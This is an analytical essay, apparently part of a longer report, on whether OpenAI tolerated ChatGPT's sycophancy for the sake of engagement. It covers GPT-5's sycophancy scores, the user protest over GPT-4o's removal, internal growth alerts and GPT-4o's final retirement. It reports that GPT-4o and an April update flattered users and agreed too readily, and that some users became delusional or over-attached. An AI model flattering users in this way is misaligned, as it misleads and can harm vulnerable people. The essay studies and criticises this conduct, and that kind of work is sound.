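An engagement motive could explain a gradual rise in flattery, if OpenAI picked each successive update partly for how often users came back. But training on users' choices between answers would have the same effect, even if nobody looked at return rates. So would deliberate work on tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Model Behavior team had, over several years, turned ChatGPT's voice from "a prudent robot to a warm, empathetic friend". Designers who want a kinder chatbot because people ask it about their divorces can still end up with one that agrees too readily.

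Evidence from other companies' models weakens the inference further. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* describes a study that gave eight language models 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then compared the models' verdicts with those of human readers. The researchers found sycophancy in GPT-4o and other models. Shared training methods could explain that as well as shared commercial pressure could.

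OpenAI's choice to go back to GG and no further is more revealing, because Altman had by then publicly called the recent versions sycophantic. If the Times reporters are right about its reasons, the company knowingly tolerated some sycophancy for the sake of something else it valued, though in this case that was the model's ability rather than usage.

### GPT-5 and its sycophancy scores

GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, was the first model for which OpenAI published a sycophancy measurement after the April failure. The company took conversations resembling real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal in training.

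OpenAI then tested the models on fixed messages chosen because they could draw out a bad answer. It compared GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced it, and with gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Offline sycophancy score | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | −64% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | −72% |

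Early A/B tests had similar results. In a random sample of answers to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary.

These results have two weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't define the score, and it trained GPT-5 to do well on a score of this kind, so good results are partly to be expected. The live figures give only the relative change. If 40 in every 1,000 GPT-4o answers were sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave about 12, but if only 4 were, it would leave about one. Without the starting level, the figures can't show how sycophantic GPT-4o still was in the summer of 2025, but they do show that OpenAI could find enough sycophancy in it to measure a large fall.

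Outside observers mostly agree that GPT-5 was an improvement. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, listed sycophancy as one of the few areas where the fast version of GPT-5 clearly improved on GPT-4o, but thought it "still isn't great". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on its study of heavy users found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises significantly better, but still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

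By August, OpenAI was counting sycophantic answers in live A/B tests, which filled the measurement gap it had blamed for the April update. If the company had wanted flattery for its effect on usage, it would have had little reason to build that measure and even less to train against it.

But OpenAI hasn't published the return rates from the same tests. The launch rules out a policy of putting engagement above everything else only if people came back less often to GPT-5 and OpenAI released it anyway. They may have come back more often because it was better at coding or made fewer mistakes, in which case OpenAI sacrificed no engagement by releasing it.

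OpenAI still learned from users' preferences, with the sycophancy score as a counterweight. GPT-5 included a router that chose which model answered each question, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included how often users preferred its responses.

It is also unclear whether the score could have stopped the launch. In May, OpenAI had promised to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, but its GPT-5 report gives no threshold above which the score would have done so. OpenAI also acknowledges there that gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories of forbidden content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. It judged the sexual content to be of low severity, promised improvements and released the model. Those results concern a different kind of harm, but they show that a worse score than an earlier model's didn't automatically delay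 a release.

### The protest and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and apparently didn't expect users to mourn the old model. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Some users were distraught. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of online reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." Others had practical complaints, for example that GPT-5 reasoned badly and contradicted itself.

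Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that he also said OpenAI would watch how many people used the model when deciding how long to keep it. Usage thus helped determine how long OpenAI kept a model that it had just measured as more sycophantic than its successor.

OpenAI's decision to give subscribers the older model back is some evidence that it would compromise on sycophancy to keep customers. But the concession was narrow, because GPT-5 remained the default for everyone else and subscribers had to ask for the older model. There is also a respectable case for restoring it that is unrelated to growth. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that even people without delusions form strong bonds with these models, and that companies should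 give users several months' notice before removing one.

The protest over the loss of GPT-4o is weak evidence that flattery makes users in general return more often. The loudest protesters were devoted to GPT-4o, and people with no strong feelings about a model don't petition for it. The version they missed was also milder than HH, the April update, which OpenAI's most vocal users had hated. If warmth does bring people back, the kind that worked seems to have been subtler than HH's.

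### Two alerts with the same name

OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy in spring 2025, which shows that it treated the April failure as serious. Its other "code orange" that year, in October, was over growth and shows that it was worried about usage six months after the failure.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced the October alert. He told staff OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He also said the new version of the chatbot, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as safer, wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The reporters write that hundreds of millions of people a day used GPT-4o after the rollback, so a 5% increase would mean at least 10 million more daily users.

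Many companies have a growth target, but Turley mentioned this one alongside a complaint about how people felt about the model, so he evidently thought that the model's manner affected usage. His message supports the growth claim more directly than anything the reporters found from April, but it does not amount to a request for flattery. A chatbot can fail to connect with people because it is slow or curt, and the reporters paraphrase this part of his message, so his exact complaint is uncertain.

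OpenAI was working on safety in the same month. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) claims a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also began testing for emotional reliance. Its safety team had estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Visits from these users would also count towards the daily target.

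### The December memo

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in response to Google's progress and told staff to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks. The priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and as an example he said OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena". In the parts of the memo quoted in Low's copy of the Journal article, Altman was therefore asking for users' approval, not for return visits.

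The reporters make the connection to usage, writing that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now enjoy its benefits, which had included a large rise in daily active users. If that is a fair account of his thinking, he valued such feedback partly because training on it brought people to the product. This would be the clearest link between the training claim and the growth claim in any of the reporting. However, it describes his view in December, after OpenAI had seen both the rise in usage and the damage.

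The same article reports that, in a move similar to April's release decision, executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay the company's next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it. This shows that competition could still outweigh employees' wishes for more time. The reporters don't mention sycophancy or a failed behaviour test, so the episode isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to block bad launches.

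### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason: OpenAI had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was among those who could use it. Only subscribers had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in 20 were a subscriber, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that about 100,000 people used GPT-4o, while the article in To Vima suggests it could be hundreds of thousands.

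Either way, OpenAI gave up some of its most loyal daily users, which a company that cared only about return visits wouldn't have done. But there were few such users, and a California judge was consolidating 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT at about the same time. The plaintiffs' lawyers credit their suits with forcing the decision. OpenAI also tried to keep what people had liked. It considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

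### From later conduct back to April

All these decisions came after the April failure, and some were responses to it. By August, OpenAI had been ridiculed for ChatGPT's flattery and knew of users who had become delusional, so it had new reasons to release a less sycophantic model. GPT-5 is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI learned from the failure than of what it wanted beforehand.

The growth goals have the opposite problem. If OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever in October, it faced less in April, and managers who set a 5% target in October may not have chosen models to increase usage in April. Still, Turley was in charge of ChatGPT both times, and return rates were already an important measure by April. The October memo makes it harder to believe that he and his colleagues ignored HH's good return figures, but it can't show how much weight they gave those figures.

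OpenAI's later conduct also fits two different explanations. The company may want as much usage as it can get without causing a scandal, or it may sincerely treat return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In either case it would release HH, withdraw it, train the next model to flatter less and then look for ways to restore the warmth when growth slowed. Under the first explanation, it released HH because it misjudged how far it could go without a scandal. Under the second, it would see the October slowdown as a sign that its model had become less helpful. The two explanations predict different decisions only for a model that raised return rates while making people worse off, and OpenAI has never published a case in which it had to make that choice.
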